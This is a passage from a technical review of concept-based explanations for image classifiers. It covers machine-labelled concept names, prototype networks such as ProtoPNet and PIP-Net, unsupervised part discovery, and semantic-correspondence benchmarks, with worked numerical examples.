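Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, leave the classifier unchanged and build the names into a factorisation. A small language model proposes 25 phrases per class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. To locate a phrase, a program draws a red circle at each of 49 positions in the image and records CLIP's score for the phrase each time. These scores form a matrix $S$ with one row per position and one column per phrase. Ordinary factorisation would learn both the amounts and the concept vectors. Here the amounts are fixed to $S$, and the method learns only the vectors $W$:

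$$\min_{W \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - SW \rVert^2$$

For a new image, the procedure is reversed. It keeps $W$ and computes the amounts from the classifier's activations, without CLIP.

Akash and colleagues measured how well the classifier's performance recovered when they inserted the top concepts and how far it fell when they removed them. Higher is better for both. On 500 ImageNet classes, the method scored 0.973 on insertion and 0.902 on deletion, compared with 0.952 and 0.939 for FACE. When they let the amounts vary freely, as in ordinary factorisation, the deletion score dropped to 0.507. CLIP's maps therefore help to find directions that matter to the classifier. Both scores depend only on the directions, so they don't test the names. Swapping the names "pointy ears" and "whiskers" after the factorisation would leave both scores unchanged.

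*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to propose concepts and a segmentation program, GroundedSAM, to decide whether each is present and to mark its pixels. It keeps a concept if GroundedSAM finds it in at least 15% of the class's images and the masks overlap sufficiently with the object, which left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. Each concept's vector is the difference in means between 100 segments with the concept and 100 segments of other concepts.

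Elisha and colleagues also gave 58 people a matching task like the one in the HU-MCD study. Participants were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx and 58.5% with ACE. ACE's score in the HU-MCD study was much lower, so results from different studies are hard to compare. The task measures whether people can recognise a group of image regions, not whether GPT-4o's phrase describes it.

The vectors in *ConEx* also matched held-out test segments better than older methods' vectors did. However, GroundedSAM had drawn those segments too. If it consistently marked a bird's whole head as "beak", the vector for "beak" would match the test segments well and still be wrong.

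### Can machine labels replace annotators?

The case for replacing annotators with these programs rests on three premises:

1. The machine's labels are accurate.
2. They are accurate for parts and specialist subjects as well as for common objects.
3. The concept that the machine names is the one the explained classifier responds to.

If all three hold, a global explanation needs no human labels. The evidence for the first premise is mixed. De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels with the human labels in CUB for 293 attributes, using 25 images for each:

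| Procedure | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Grid of 25 images, concept name only | 65.9% |
| Grid of 25 images, with reference images | 69.5% |
| One image at a time, with reference images | 74.0% |

Labelling one image at a time takes 25 times as many requests and would have raised the cost for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. Some of the disagreements with CUB's labels are not GPT-4.1's mistakes, because a single crowd worker without expertise supplied each label, and telling a red belly from a rufous one is partly subjective. Comparing GPT-4.1's labels with those of several bird experts would show its accuracy more clearly.

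When a concept is rare, even a moderate error rate can make most positive labels wrong. In a related test, GPT-4.1 marked a concept as present in 19.8% of ordinary images without it. At that rate, if 5% of photographs show a red crown, only 21% of the positive labels would be right, even if GPT-4.1 found every red crown. De Santis and colleagues reduce this problem by using the autoencoder to pick images likely to show the concept. But someone estimating how often red crowns occur in the whole dataset can't rely on that selection.

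### Parts are harder to name than objects

The second premise does worse. Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations*, tested four open multimodal models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They drew a box around each object or part, using the human annotations, and asked for its name in one word. For PASCAL-Part and LIP, a collection of photographs of people, the models chose from a list. ADE20K has about 3,000 names, too many for a list, so the models answered freely and a program picked the closest name. The ranges run from the worst model to the best:

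| Collection | Objects named correctly | Parts named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Part | 62.2–88.6% | 15.5–51.1% |
| LIP | 81.8–99.9% | 14.4–48.1% |
| ADE20K | 4.0–26.6% | 6.1–43.7% |

The paper's abstract reports 62% to 88% accuracy for objects, but this range applies only to PASCAL-Part. The higher figures for LIP are not very informative, because "person" is its only object class. For parts, even the best model was right only about half the time on PASCAL-Part, although it didn't have to locate the part.

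Some of these errors have simple causes. Only exact matches counted as correct, so a reasonable synonym could be scored as wrong. Small parts also lose detail, and in a test on 500 images, enlarging the crops to 512 by 512 pixels raised the best model's accuracy on parts from 44.2% to 51.0%. Larger models did better on parts in all three collections. None of the four models was among the strongest available in 2026, so the figures probably understate what is now possible.

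Describing a part is harder still. *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds concepts from a part and an attribute, such as a head with a clean white crown. A language model lists an object's parts and then the visible features of each part. To test whether programs can find such concepts, Liu and colleagues added machine-written attributes to the hand-drawn masks of two part collections. In the collection based on PartImageNet, when the programs also had to identify the object, their masks for plain parts overlapped the human masks by an average of 38% to 62% (IoU). For combinations of part and attribute in classes absent from training, the overlap was 14% to 30%. Some of the gap may arise because the figures for plain parts do not separate familiar classes from new ones.

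These attributes can be wrong for a given photograph. In the bird collection, language models wrote the descriptions for groups of species. The group containing the California, herring and western gulls has the concept "mid-gray mantle over clean white underparts". A young herring gull is mottled brown, so a photograph of one would get the wrong attribute if the label follows the species. This is similar to the majority vote that gave every crow in CUB black wings. Liu and colleagues check randomly chosen samples by hand and correct the discrepancies they find, but the paper's supplement does not give an error rate.

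Medical images add another problem, because few people can judge the labels. Akash and colleagues' method had the best deletion score on retinal photographs, 0.954 compared with 0.863 for FACE. In one example, the label "drusen-like structures" fell on the yellow deposits typical of age-related macular degeneration. But the deletion score doesn't measure how often an eye doctor would accept the labels.

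### Snow or brightness?

The third premise can fail even if every label is correct. Suppose a classifier recognises ski slopes by means of a direction that responds to brightness. An analyst has 1,000 photographs:

| | Bright, direction active | Dark, direction inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 180 | 20 |
| No snow | 20 | 780 |

The dark photographs with snow were taken at dusk, and the bright ones without snow show white beaches. A multimodal model given ten active and ten inactive photographs will probably name the direction "snow". If it then labels all 1,000 photographs for snow correctly, its labels will match the direction's activity in 960 of them, and a person who checks the labels will find no errors. The explanation "this classifier recognises ski slopes by their snow" is still false, because a white beach would raise the score and a slope at dusk would not.

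Akash and colleagues argue that the classifier's own activations determine which names their method keeps, because a name whose map matches nothing in the activations gets little weight. However, the method would also keep "snow" as the name for a brightness activation that is 4 wherever CLIP's score for snow is 1, and 0 everywhere else. It would learn a "snow" vector of 4 and rebuild the activations perfectly. Removing "snow" would then remove the brightness signal and lower the ski-slope score, so the name would also pass the deletion test. On a white beach, where the activation is also 4, the method would wrongly report one unit of "snow" and highlight the sand.

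De Santis and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, writing that "a concept name is only a hypothesis". They therefore train a new bottleneck on GPT-4.1's labels instead of using the autoencoder's concepts directly. The value called "snow" then has to match labels for snow, including on beaches, if the training images contain any. But this explains the new model, not the original classifier, and even the new model may recognise snow by the wrong features. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that concept predictions often depend on parts of the image where the concept is not, and that correlations between concepts can cause this.

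GPT-4.1's labels seem to depend more on the concept's name than on the reference images. When De Santis and colleagues replaced 5 of the 25 reference images with images of a different concept, GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate on the 293 test images of that other concept rose only from 19.8% to 23.2%. The increase was not statistically significant, although with this sample size a true increase of eight points is still plausible. Relying on the name protects the labels from stray reference images, but it also means that once GPT-4.1 has chosen the name "snow", reference images of bright beaches may do little to correct it.

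Some methods would not report snow at all. *ConEx* filters concepts by their overlap with the object, so it would probably drop snow from an explanation of "husky", even if the classifier relied on it. Liu and colleagues also suppress the background by multiplying each concept's map by a mask of the object. They do this inside a bottleneck model, where it changes what the final classifier receives, whereas leaving the background out of an explanation of an existing classifier only hides its influence.

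A better way to test the name is to look at the photographs where the label and the direction disagree. In the example there are only 40, so a random sample of 50 photographs would contain about two of them and would have a 13% chance of containing none. The machine's labels make all 40 easy to find. A person who sees beaches in one group and snow at dusk in the other can quickly guess that the direction responds to brightness, and can test this by darkening a bright photograph of snow.

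### What a small check by hand can do

Supporters of machine labels can reply to the first two premises that the labels need not be perfect if someone measures their errors. Let $h$ be the share of images with the concept that the machine marks correctly, $f$ the share of images without it that the machine marks by mistake, and $q$ the share of all images that it marks. The true share of images with the concept is then

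$$p = \frac{q - f}{h - f}$$

If a hand-checked sample gives $h = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$, and the machine marks half of all photographs, the true share of photographs with the concept is 0.3/0.6 = 50%. Measuring $f$ on 100 images without the concept gives it a standard error of 0.04. If $f$ is really 0.16 or 0.24, the true share is 53% or 46%, which is close enough for most purposes.

For a rare concept, the same sample is far too small. If the machine marks 24% of the photographs, the estimate is 0.04/0.6 = 6.7%, but it rises to 12.5% if $f$ is 0.16 and falls to zero if $f$ is 0.24. It is better to have people check every photograph that the machine marked. For 10,000 photographs, that is 2,400 checks, which would cost 29 dollars at 1.2 cents each. This removes all the false alarms but cannot recover the fifth of the real cases that the machine missed.

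The checks also have to cover each concept separately, because an average over all concepts can hide a few whose labels are nearly always wrong. Checking 100 images for each of De Santis and colleagues' 278 bird concepts would cost about 334 dollars at the same price. That is more than eight times the cost of labelling up to 1,000 images per concept with GPT-4.1, but a tenth of the cost of having people label all those images.

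## What counts as a part, and classifiers built from learned parts

Vision-language models name parts much less reliably than whole objects. Some classifiers learn parts from class labels alone, and the parts are named only after training. Whether these classifiers do learn parts depends on the definition. A part usually means a spatially bounded piece of an object that other objects of the same kind also have, such as a wing or a wheel.

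A stripe is a concept but not a part, because stripes can cover a whole zebra and also appear on shirts and awnings. Zhang and Zhu use this difference to train a network. They push each filter to respond at only one position in an image, assuming that a filter that responds in many places represents a colour or texture rather than a part. Objects in a scene are not parts either, because a field is still complete after a horse leaves it, whereas a horse needs its head to be complete.

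Superpixels have clear boundaries, but these follow colour, so an algorithm may cut a black wing with a white bar into three superpixels and merge a brown wing with the brown back beside it. *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (2026) notes that SLIC superpixels spill over faint part boundaries, and that the fixed square patches in many networks mix two parts at a boundary. A patch can also help a classifier tell species apart without being a part. For example, it might show half a wing and some sky.

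### Necks, wings and missing tails

The definition does not settle every case. A bird's neck has no clear edge, and PartImageNet has no label for it, so annotators have to divide its pixels between head and body. CUB avoids the problem by marking each of 15 body parts with a single point, which leaves the boundaries undefined.

Left and right wings can count as one part or two. An explanation of how a network recognises a flicker probably doesn't need to distinguish them, because both wings have the same pattern, but CUB labels them separately. A detector that responds to whichever wing faces the camera would match CUB's left-wing label in only about half of the photographs, so it would look unreliable even though it finds a wing every time.

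A photograph of a flicker taken from the front may not show its tail. A global explanation that reports how often a part matters therefore needs to state whether the rate is out of all photographs or only those that show the part. If the tail is visible in 60 of 100 photographs and affects the score in 54 of those 60, it matters in 54% of all photographs and in 90% of those that show it.

### What a part name leaves out

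The long-billed curlew and the marbled godwit are both brown wading birds with long beaks, but the curlew's beak curves down and the godwit's curves slightly up. A vocabulary of parts does not include terms for colour or shape, so an explanation that lists "beak" for both species may be right about where the network found its evidence, but it omits the curve that distinguishes them.

One remedy is to attach a description to each part. In *Interpretable Object Recognition by Semantic Prototype Analysis*, Wan, Wang and Chen present SPANet, a classifier that uses CLIP to match learned parts with phrases such as "pointed ear". The phrases can be wrong when CLIP is wrong. An example patch alone is ambiguous, because a picture of a curlew's beak shows its colour, length and curve all at once. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses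 this ambiguity, and LucidPPN, a later design, separates colour from shape inside the classifier.

### ProtoPNet

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. It classifies an image by comparing its patches with stored feature vectors called prototypes. For a bird photograph, the convolutional layers produce a grid of 7 by 7 feature vectors. Each class has ten prototypes $p_j$, and the network computes

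$$g_j(x) = \max_{z}\; \log\frac{\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad s_c = \sum_j w_{c,j}\,g_j(x)$$

where $z$ runs over the 49 feature vectors and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the similarity finite when a patch matches exactly. Only the best match for each prototype counts, wherever it is in the image.

Suppose the flicker has a head prototype at (2, 1), $\epsilon$ = 0.0001, and a photograph has three patches at (2, 1.1), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The squared distances are 0.01, 1 and 4, which give similarities of 4.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The maximum is 4.6. If the flicker's wing prototype has a maximum similarity of 2.4 and both weights are 1, the flicker scores 4.6 + 2.4 = 7.0. A second species whose two prototypes have maximum similarities of 0.7 and 1.1 scores 1.8, so the network classifies the photograph as a flicker. In a real example from the paper,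 a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker matched that species' head prototype with a similarity of 6.499 and its wing prototype with 4.392.

Training has three stages:

1. Adjust the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. Apart from penalising wrong answers, this stage pulls at least one patch of each image towards a prototype of its own class and pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other classes.
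2. Replace each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training image of its class, so that people can look at the patch it came from.
3. Refit the weights $w_{c,j}$. The weight between a prototype and any class but its own starts at −0.5, and this stage moves it towards 0.

ProtoPNet's accuracy on CUB ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the same convolutional network without prototypes, depending on the network used. It needed no part labels, but Chen and colleagues used the dataset's hand-drawn boxes to crop each photograph to the bird. Three networks trained on uncropped photographs had accuracies of 72.7% to 75.7%, compared with 78.0% to 80.2% for the same types of network on cropped ones.

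The ten patches for a class are a global explanation of a kind, since the network uses the same ones for every image. However, 200 species have 2,000 prototypes, none of which has a name. Training also discourages prototypes from matching parts that several species share. For example, a prototype for a chipping sparrow's wing has to match that wing but not the almost identical wing of a field sparrow (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*).

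### Later designs

Most later designs keep the steps of comparing, taking the maximum and summing, but change how the network learns its prototypes or how many it has. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) sets out these steps in a general form. ProtoTree, from *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020), arranges prototypes in a decision tree and chooses each branch by whether one prototype is present. This reduces the number of prototypes by a factor of ten.

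Having fewer prototypes can make each one harder to understand. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with pictures of two children who are happy if the sun or a dog is present. A network trained only on class labels can store the sun and the dog as a single prototype, because both indicate the same class.

PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes before it sees any class labels. It makes two altered copies of each image, for example with different colours, and rewards the network for assigning matching patches to the same prototype. Each patch has a list of probabilities, one per prototype, that add up to 1. If $z'_p$ and $z''_p$ are these lists for the two copies of patch $p$, and there are $N$ patches, the penalty is

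$$L_A = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} \log\left(z'_p \cdot z''_p\right)$$

With two prototypes and the lists (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the product is 0.74 and the penalty is 0.30. The penalty is zero only if both copies of the patch belong entirely to the same prototype. A second term makes the network use every prototype, because it could otherwise assign all patches to one. Classes share prototypes, and all weights are zero or positive, so a prototype can only count in favour of a class. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) notes that PIP-Net doesn't need ProtoPNet's second training stage.

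The penalty compares two copies of the same photograph, so it never directly rewards the network for matching the beaks of two different birds. That may be one reason *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) still finds PIP-Net prototypes that mix several concepts. The paper proposes adjusting these prototypes with users' help.

Other designs, such as ProtoPFormer, use transformers, which divide an image into square patches and let every patch exchange information with all the others. A patch's feature vector can contain information from elsewhere in the image, so a highlighted head doesn't prove that the evidence came from the head. The late layers of convolutional networks have a similar problem.

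All of these networks explain only their own predictions. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) explains an existing classifier by fitting prototypes to it after training. Another problem is that prototypes can all settle on the one region that best separates the classes. Earlier designs added penalties to discourage this. According to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), these penalties are insufficient, so it builds the separation between prototypes into the geometry of the feature space instead. Prototypes with different directions in that space may still represent the same part, since one could represent the colour of the head and another its shape.

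### Does a prototype land on the same part every time?

Huang and colleagues used CUB's part annotations to test this. For each test image of a prototype's class, they drew a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the spot where the prototype matched best, and recorded which of the 15 annotated points fell inside. If $o_{j,i}(x)$ is 1 when part $i$ is in prototype $j$'s box and 0 otherwise, the prototype is consistent when

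$$\max_i\; \frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x \in X_c} o_{j,i}(x) \ge 0.8$$

If there are 30 test images, at least one part has to be in the box in 24 of them. The consistency score is the share of prototypes that pass. The stability score is the average share of images in which the box still contains exactly the same parts after the researchers add random noise. The table shows the range over five convolutional networks.

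| Design | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5% | 19.8–28.9% | 68.7–73.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6% | 53.8–60.4% | 78.0–80.2% |
| ProtoPool (shares prototypes between classes) | 32.4–48.5% | 55.3–62.7% | 78.4–82.0% |
| TesNet (separates prototypes geometrically) | 46.8–63.1% | 58.2–67.5% | 81.4–84.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' design | 56.5–72.0% | 63.5–72.1% | 82.5–86.5% |

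At least two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes failed the test, so a few well-chosen example patches are weak evidence about the other prototypes. ProtoTree's low scores are consistent with the sun-and-dog argument, but the test may be unfair to designs that share prototypes between classes, because it assumes that each prototype belongs to one class.

Huang and colleagues improved the scores with two changes. The first was to count each prototype only towards its own class, so the chipping sparrow's prototype no longer lowers the score of a field sparrow with the same wing. In a ResNet-34 network, this raised consistency from 52.9% to 67.5% and the average number of similar prototypes in other classes from 3.9 to 8.5, which suggests that the old rule had kept species from sharing parts. The second was to make late layers preserve the spatial layout of early ones, which brought consistency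 to 70.6%.

A prototype that moves between beak and crown could still pass the consistency test, because in an image 224 pixels wide the box covers a tenth of the area and can contain the beak, eye, crown and throat together. But if a species' tail is out of view in a quarter of the photographs, a tail prototype can reach only 0.75 and fails, unless some other annotated part is usually in the box. A prototype that always matches empty sky gets a perfect stability score, because its box contains no parts before or after the noise is added.

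Among the designs that Huang and colleagues compared, higher accuracy generally went with higher consistency. They argue that this is expected because a network that compares a head with a stomach will make mistakes. But when *OPAL* (2026) removed two components from its prototype network, accuracy barely changed while consistency and stability fell markedly. The complete network scored 50.5 for consistency and 75.9 for stability, second best on both measures in its comparison. Anyone who wants consistent prototypes therefore has to measure consistency directly, which requires part labels. Of the five datasets in the *OPAL* study, only CUB has them.

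### When similar patches look different to people

A prototype explanation assumes that patches with similar feature vectors also look similar to people. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption with two experiments on ProtoPNet.

The first experiment used correctly classified bird photographs in which a head prototype matched the head. The researchers changed some pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels so that the prototype would match somewhere else. People could not see the difference, but the head prototype now matched a bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had originally had to the head. The network still classified all the altered photographs correctly, so its classifications did not reveal that the explanation no longer made sense.

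In the second experiment, they compressed the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as JPEGs at 20% quality and trained new networks. When they tested these networks on an uncompressed photograph of one of those species, its similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply, although the compressed and uncompressed versions look almost the same. The networks had learned to use traces of the compression. The explanation would have highlighted the head and shown another head beside it, with no sign that compression mattered.

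Deliberate pixel changes can mislead almost any neural network, so the first experiment reveals no special weakness of prototypes. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves call such noise a known weak spot. The JPEG experiment is harder to dismiss, because real collections often combine images from several sources. It resembles the lipstick example, except that here the explanation points to the right place for the wrong reason.

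Another reply is to train networks to ignore such differences. Hoffmann and colleagues found that adding altered images to the training data made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. Nauta and colleagues do something similar with the two altered copies in PIP-Net, and state that their prototypes close the gap between feature similarity and human perception. However, this only teaches the network to ignore the alterations used in training. If JPEG compression is not among them, the penalty $L_A$ does not stop a prototype from depending on it.

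### Discovering parts that all classes share

Part discovery methods look for a small number of parts, often about eight, that occur in all classes. They assign every position in an image to one of these parts or to the background, so they produce a set of masks instead of the single best match that ProtoPNet reports.

*SCOPS* (2019) learns such masks from images of one kind of object. If $R_k(p)$ is the strength of part $k$ at position $p$, and $c_k$ is the part's average position, weighted by $R_k$, its concentration loss is

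$$L_{\text{con}} = \sum_k \frac{\sum_p \lVert p - c_k\rVert^2\, R_k(p)}{\sum_p R_k(p)}$$

This keeps each part compact. An equivariance loss makes the masks consistent, so rotating the photograph should rotate the masks with it. According to *Weakly Supervised Object Segmentation by Background Conditional Divergence* (2025), a further loss uses saliency maps from a trained classification network to guide the parts towards meaningful regions.

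PDiscoNet (2023) instead learns parts by training on a classification task. It compares the feature vector at each position with one learned vector per part and averages the features assigned to each part. The same linear classifier then scores every part, and the class score is the mean of these scores, so each part's contribution is easy to read off. During training, the method randomly drops whole parts to prevent the network from relying on just one. An explanation showing that many parts matter therefore partly reflects this training, not just the birds in the images.

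PDiscoNet also uses a concentration loss, which suits beaks but not flowers or snakes. *PDiscoFormer* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with total variation, which adds up the changes between neighbouring positions and so roughly measures the length of a part's boundary. For example, if a photograph shows two flowers, each 10 by 10 pixels, with centres 100 pixels apart, treating both as one part gives a concentration loss of about 2,517, compared with 16.5 for a single flower. The total variation only doubles, from about 40 to 80, and would be the same if the flowers were closer together. PDiscoFormer can therefore mark both flowers as the same part.

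The method starts from DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels. To see what each loss contributes, Aniraj and colleagues removed one loss at a time and compared the discovered parts with human annotations, using the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The index measures how often the method and the annotators agree on whether two annotated places belong to the same part, with a correction for chance agreement. Random assignment scores about 0 and perfect agreement scores 100.

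| Loss removed | What the loss rewards | ARI, birds (16 parts) | ARI, PartImageNet (25 parts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.8 | 59.3 |
| Total variation | short boundaries | 51.8 | 25.4 |
| Orthogonality | parts with different feature vectors | 50.9 | 58.9 |
| Equivariance | masks that move with the image | 30.6 | 54.2 |
| Presence | every part occurring somewhere in each batch of images | 34.3 | 58.3 |
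| Background | a background region in every image | 43.1 | 49.1 |
| Entropy | each position belonging to one part | 45.7 | 54.5 |

Removing the presence loss raised accuracy on birds from 88.7% to 89.0% but reduced agreement with human parts by more than a third. As with prototypes, a classifier can be accurate without learning good parts.

Aniraj and colleagues also compared PDiscoFormer with earlier methods:

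| Method | ARI, birds (16 parts) | ARI, PartImageNet (50 parts) |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering features of DINO, an earlier transformer | 26.1 | 16.5 |
| PDiscoNet | 38.1 | 14.2 |
| PDiscoNet with the DINOv2 transformer | 43.4 | 27.8 |
| PDiscoFormer | 55.8 | 62.2 |

On birds, about a third of the improvement over PDiscoNet comes from the better transformer, and the rest comes from the other changes. Agreement is still far from complete. The bird figures also don't measure whether the masks' edges are right, because CUB marks parts only with points.

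With eight parts, PDiscoNet with the newer transformer classified 97.4% of flower photographs correctly, but the area it marked as flower overlapped the true area by only 13.2% (IoU). PDiscoFormer reached 99.6% accuracy and 69.6% overlap. PDiscoNet could probably classify flowers from the wrong regions because a transformer's patches share information.

More recent work looks for better part boundaries. *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (2025) attributes blurred parts to very similar feature vectors across different parts of an object. Part-DINO, the method in *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, needs no training on a new dataset. It groups DINO features by regions that follow the image's geometry instead of by square patches.

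Naming shared parts takes far less time than naming prototypes. At the 24 seconds per concept estimated earlier, one person could name 16 parts for all 200 bird species in about six minutes, while ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes would take 13 hours. But someone has to choose the number of parts in advance, and a poor choice can make the parts impossible to name. PDiscoFormer put the beak and legs into the same part when it had four parts, and separated different regions of the wing when it had 16.

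## Finding the same part in another image

Marking the beak in one photograph defines the part, so the user doesn't have to choose a number of parts. A program then has to find the same part in other photographs. A match between points that have the same role on two different objects, such as the beak tips of two birds, is called a semantic correspondence.

Matching the same part on two different objects is harder than matching two views of one object. When software stitches two overlapping photographs into a panorama, the same physical point appears in both and usually looks nearly the same. But a heron's beak and a sparrow's beak differ in colour, length and texture, and the two birds may face different ways.

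Image retrieval finds whole photographs that resemble a given one, but it does not match points between them. Segmentation can outline the beak in each of two photographs, but it does not show that the outlines contain the same part. *3×2* (Thai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines segmentation and correspondence to divide 3D objects into parts. It gets sharp outlines from a segmentation model and uses correspondence to name the parts, since matching every pixel separately would be slow and leave the boundaries uncertain.

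Most methods match each point to the point in the other image with the most similar features, so they depend on similar parts having similar features. This often fails, because a twig can look more like one bird's beak than another bird's beak does. Some methods therefore add a rule that keeps the matches geometrically consistent.

### How Hyperpixel Flow matches points

Min, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperpixel Flow*, match two photographs in four steps:

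1. Run both photographs through a trained classifier, take the feature maps of several layers, enlarge them to the same size and stack them. Each position now has one long feature vector that combines fine detail from early layers with more meaningful features from later ones.
2. Compare every position in the first photograph with every position in the second. The appearance score of a match is the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors, with negative values set to zero, raised to a power $d$.
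3. Compute each match's offset, which is the distance and direction from the point's position in the first photograph to its position in the second. Add up the appearance scores of all matches that share an offset. These totals are the votes.
4. Multiply each match's appearance score by the votes for its offset, and keep the highest-scoring match for each point.

If match $m$ links feature vectors $u$ and $v$, and $B(m)$ contains all matches with the same offset, including $m$ itself, then

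$$a(m) = \max(0,\ \cos(u,v))^d, \qquad \text{score}(m) = a(m) \sum_{m' \in B(m)} a(m')$$

Suppose $d$ is 2 and a beak in the first photograph has two possible matches in the second. One is a twig with a similarity of 0.9, so its appearance score is 0.9² = 0.81. No other match shares its offset, so the offset gets only the twig's own vote and the twig's final score is 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.66. The other is a real beak with a similarity of 0.8, so its appearance score is 0.8² = 0.64. Four more matches, for the eye, crown, throat and wing, have the same similarity and offset, so the votes sum to 5 × 0.64 = 3.2. The real beak's final score is 0.64 × 3.2 = 2.05, so it is chosen over the twig despite its lower similarity.

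The power $d$ keeps large numbers of poor matches from winning the vote. A hundred unrelated background matches with a similarity of 0.1 add 10 votes if $d$ is 1, 1 vote if it is 2, and 0.1 if it is 3. Min and colleagues use 3. Nearly equal offsets should also add to each other's votes, so *Beyond Local Explanations* (2025), which uses Hyperpixel Flow to explain classifiers, smooths the votes across neighbouring offsets.

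On PF-PASCAL, a benchmark whose paired photographs show objects from the same viewpoint, choosing the most similar feature vector put 69.0% of the test points close enough to the right place. Voting raised this to 81.4%, and setting $d$ to 3 raised it to 84.8%.

The method needs marked points only to choose the layers. With one labelled pair of photographs for each of 20 classes, it still placed 83.9% of the points correctly on average, compared with 74.7% when the layers were chosen at random.

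The voting rule assumes that all parts of an object move by the same amount, which is false when the object turns or changes size. Suppose a bird's beak is 20 pixels from the left edge and its tail is 80, and a second bird faces the other way, with its beak at 80 and its tail at 20. The offsets are +60 and −60, so the two correct matches count toward different offsets. If the second bird faces the same way but appears twice as large, points at 10, 20 and 30 move to 20, 40 and 60, and the offsets of +10, +20 and +30 are again all different. Rathore and Tadepalli report that Hyperpixel Flow works well only on visually similar photographs, and they retrieve a similar one before matching.

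### The standard score and benchmark

The usual measure of matching accuracy is the percentage of correct keypoints (PCK). Annotators mark the same keypoints in both photographs. The program receives the keypoints in one photograph and predicts their positions in the other. If $p_i$ is the true position of keypoint $i$, $\hat{p}_i$ is the predicted one, and $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of a box around the object, then

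$$\mathrm{PCK} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\lVert \hat{p}_i - p_i \rVert \le \alpha \max(w, h)\big]$$

The tolerance $\alpha$ is usually 0.1. For a bird whose box measures 300 by 200 pixels, a prediction counts as correct if it is within 30 pixels of the true point. The bird's eye may well be that close to the base of its beak, so a program that confuses the two could still be scored as correct. As *SimpleMatch* (2026) notes in its definition, $w$ and $h$ can also be the dimensions of the whole image, which makes the test easier.

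Min and colleagues also introduced SPair-71k, now the standard benchmark. It contains 70,958 pairs of photographs in 18 categories, such as birds, cars and chairs, with between 3 and 30 keypoints per pair. The objects differ in viewpoint and size, and some are partly hidden. Hyperpixel Flow scored 28.2% on this benchmark. SPair-71k is much harder than the older PF-PASCAL. Predicting that every keypoint stays at the same coordinates scores 37.0% on PF-PASCAL but 5.6% on SPair-71k.

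Papers average PCK either per keypoint or per image, and the two kinds of score are not interchangeable. Suppose a program gets 18 of 20 keypoints right in one image pair and 1 of 4 in another. Its per-keypoint score is 19/24, or 79%. Its per-image score is the average of 90% and 25%, or 57.5%. *Gromov Wasserstein Optimal Transport for Semantic Correspondences* (2026) reports SPair-71k results both ways. Hyperpixel Flow's 28.2% is a per-image score.

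### Where the features come from

SIFT Flow, an early method by Liu and colleagues, compared hand-made descriptors, which use a fixed formula to summarise the directions of edges around each point and so need no training or labels. However, Min and colleagues argue that hand-made descriptors do not capture enough meaning to match objects that look very different. The classifier layers in Hyperpixel Flow capture more, but training the classifier requires a class label for every image.

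Self-supervised transformers learn from images without labels. DINO (2021) learned to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same photograph, and DINOv2 (2023) and DINOv3 (2025) extended this approach to much larger image collections. Even without labels for parts, their feature vectors for two beaks are often similar. *MARCO* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 53.9% on SPair-71k for choosing the most similar DINOv2 vector. This method uses no geometric rule and scores nearly twice as high as Hyperpixel Flow.

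These scores depend on the settings. *When Position Favors the Wrong Part* (Wang, 2026) measured 61.1% per keypoint for DINOv3 but quotes a result of 50.6% from another paper.

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. DIFT adds noise to a photograph, runs it through such a model and uses the activations as features. The usual choice is Stable Diffusion, which was trained on images with captions but no marked parts. Its features capture fine local detail, while DINOv2's are better for identifying parts. Combining them works better than using either alone, but requires running two large networks.

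Other methods add training for matching. DIY-SC fine-tunes the features on automatically generated matches, which are produced with the help of 3D shape information, a form of weak supervision. GeoAware-SC, Jamais Vu and MARCO learn from the keypoints in SPair-71k's training pairs. MARCO adds small trainable layers to DINOv2 and needs no diffusion model.

*Déjà Vu* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improves how the program chooses among possible matches, without changing the features. Adding this method to DIY-SC raises the score only from 71.6% to 71.7%. The paper's best result without keypoints or information about 3D shape uses CleanDIFT, a fine-tuned diffusion model. The table gives per-image scores on SPair-71k.

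| Method | Year | Supervision | PCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpixel Flow | 2019 | class labels, and keypoints to choose the layers | 28.2% |
| DIFT | 2023 | captions | 52.9% |
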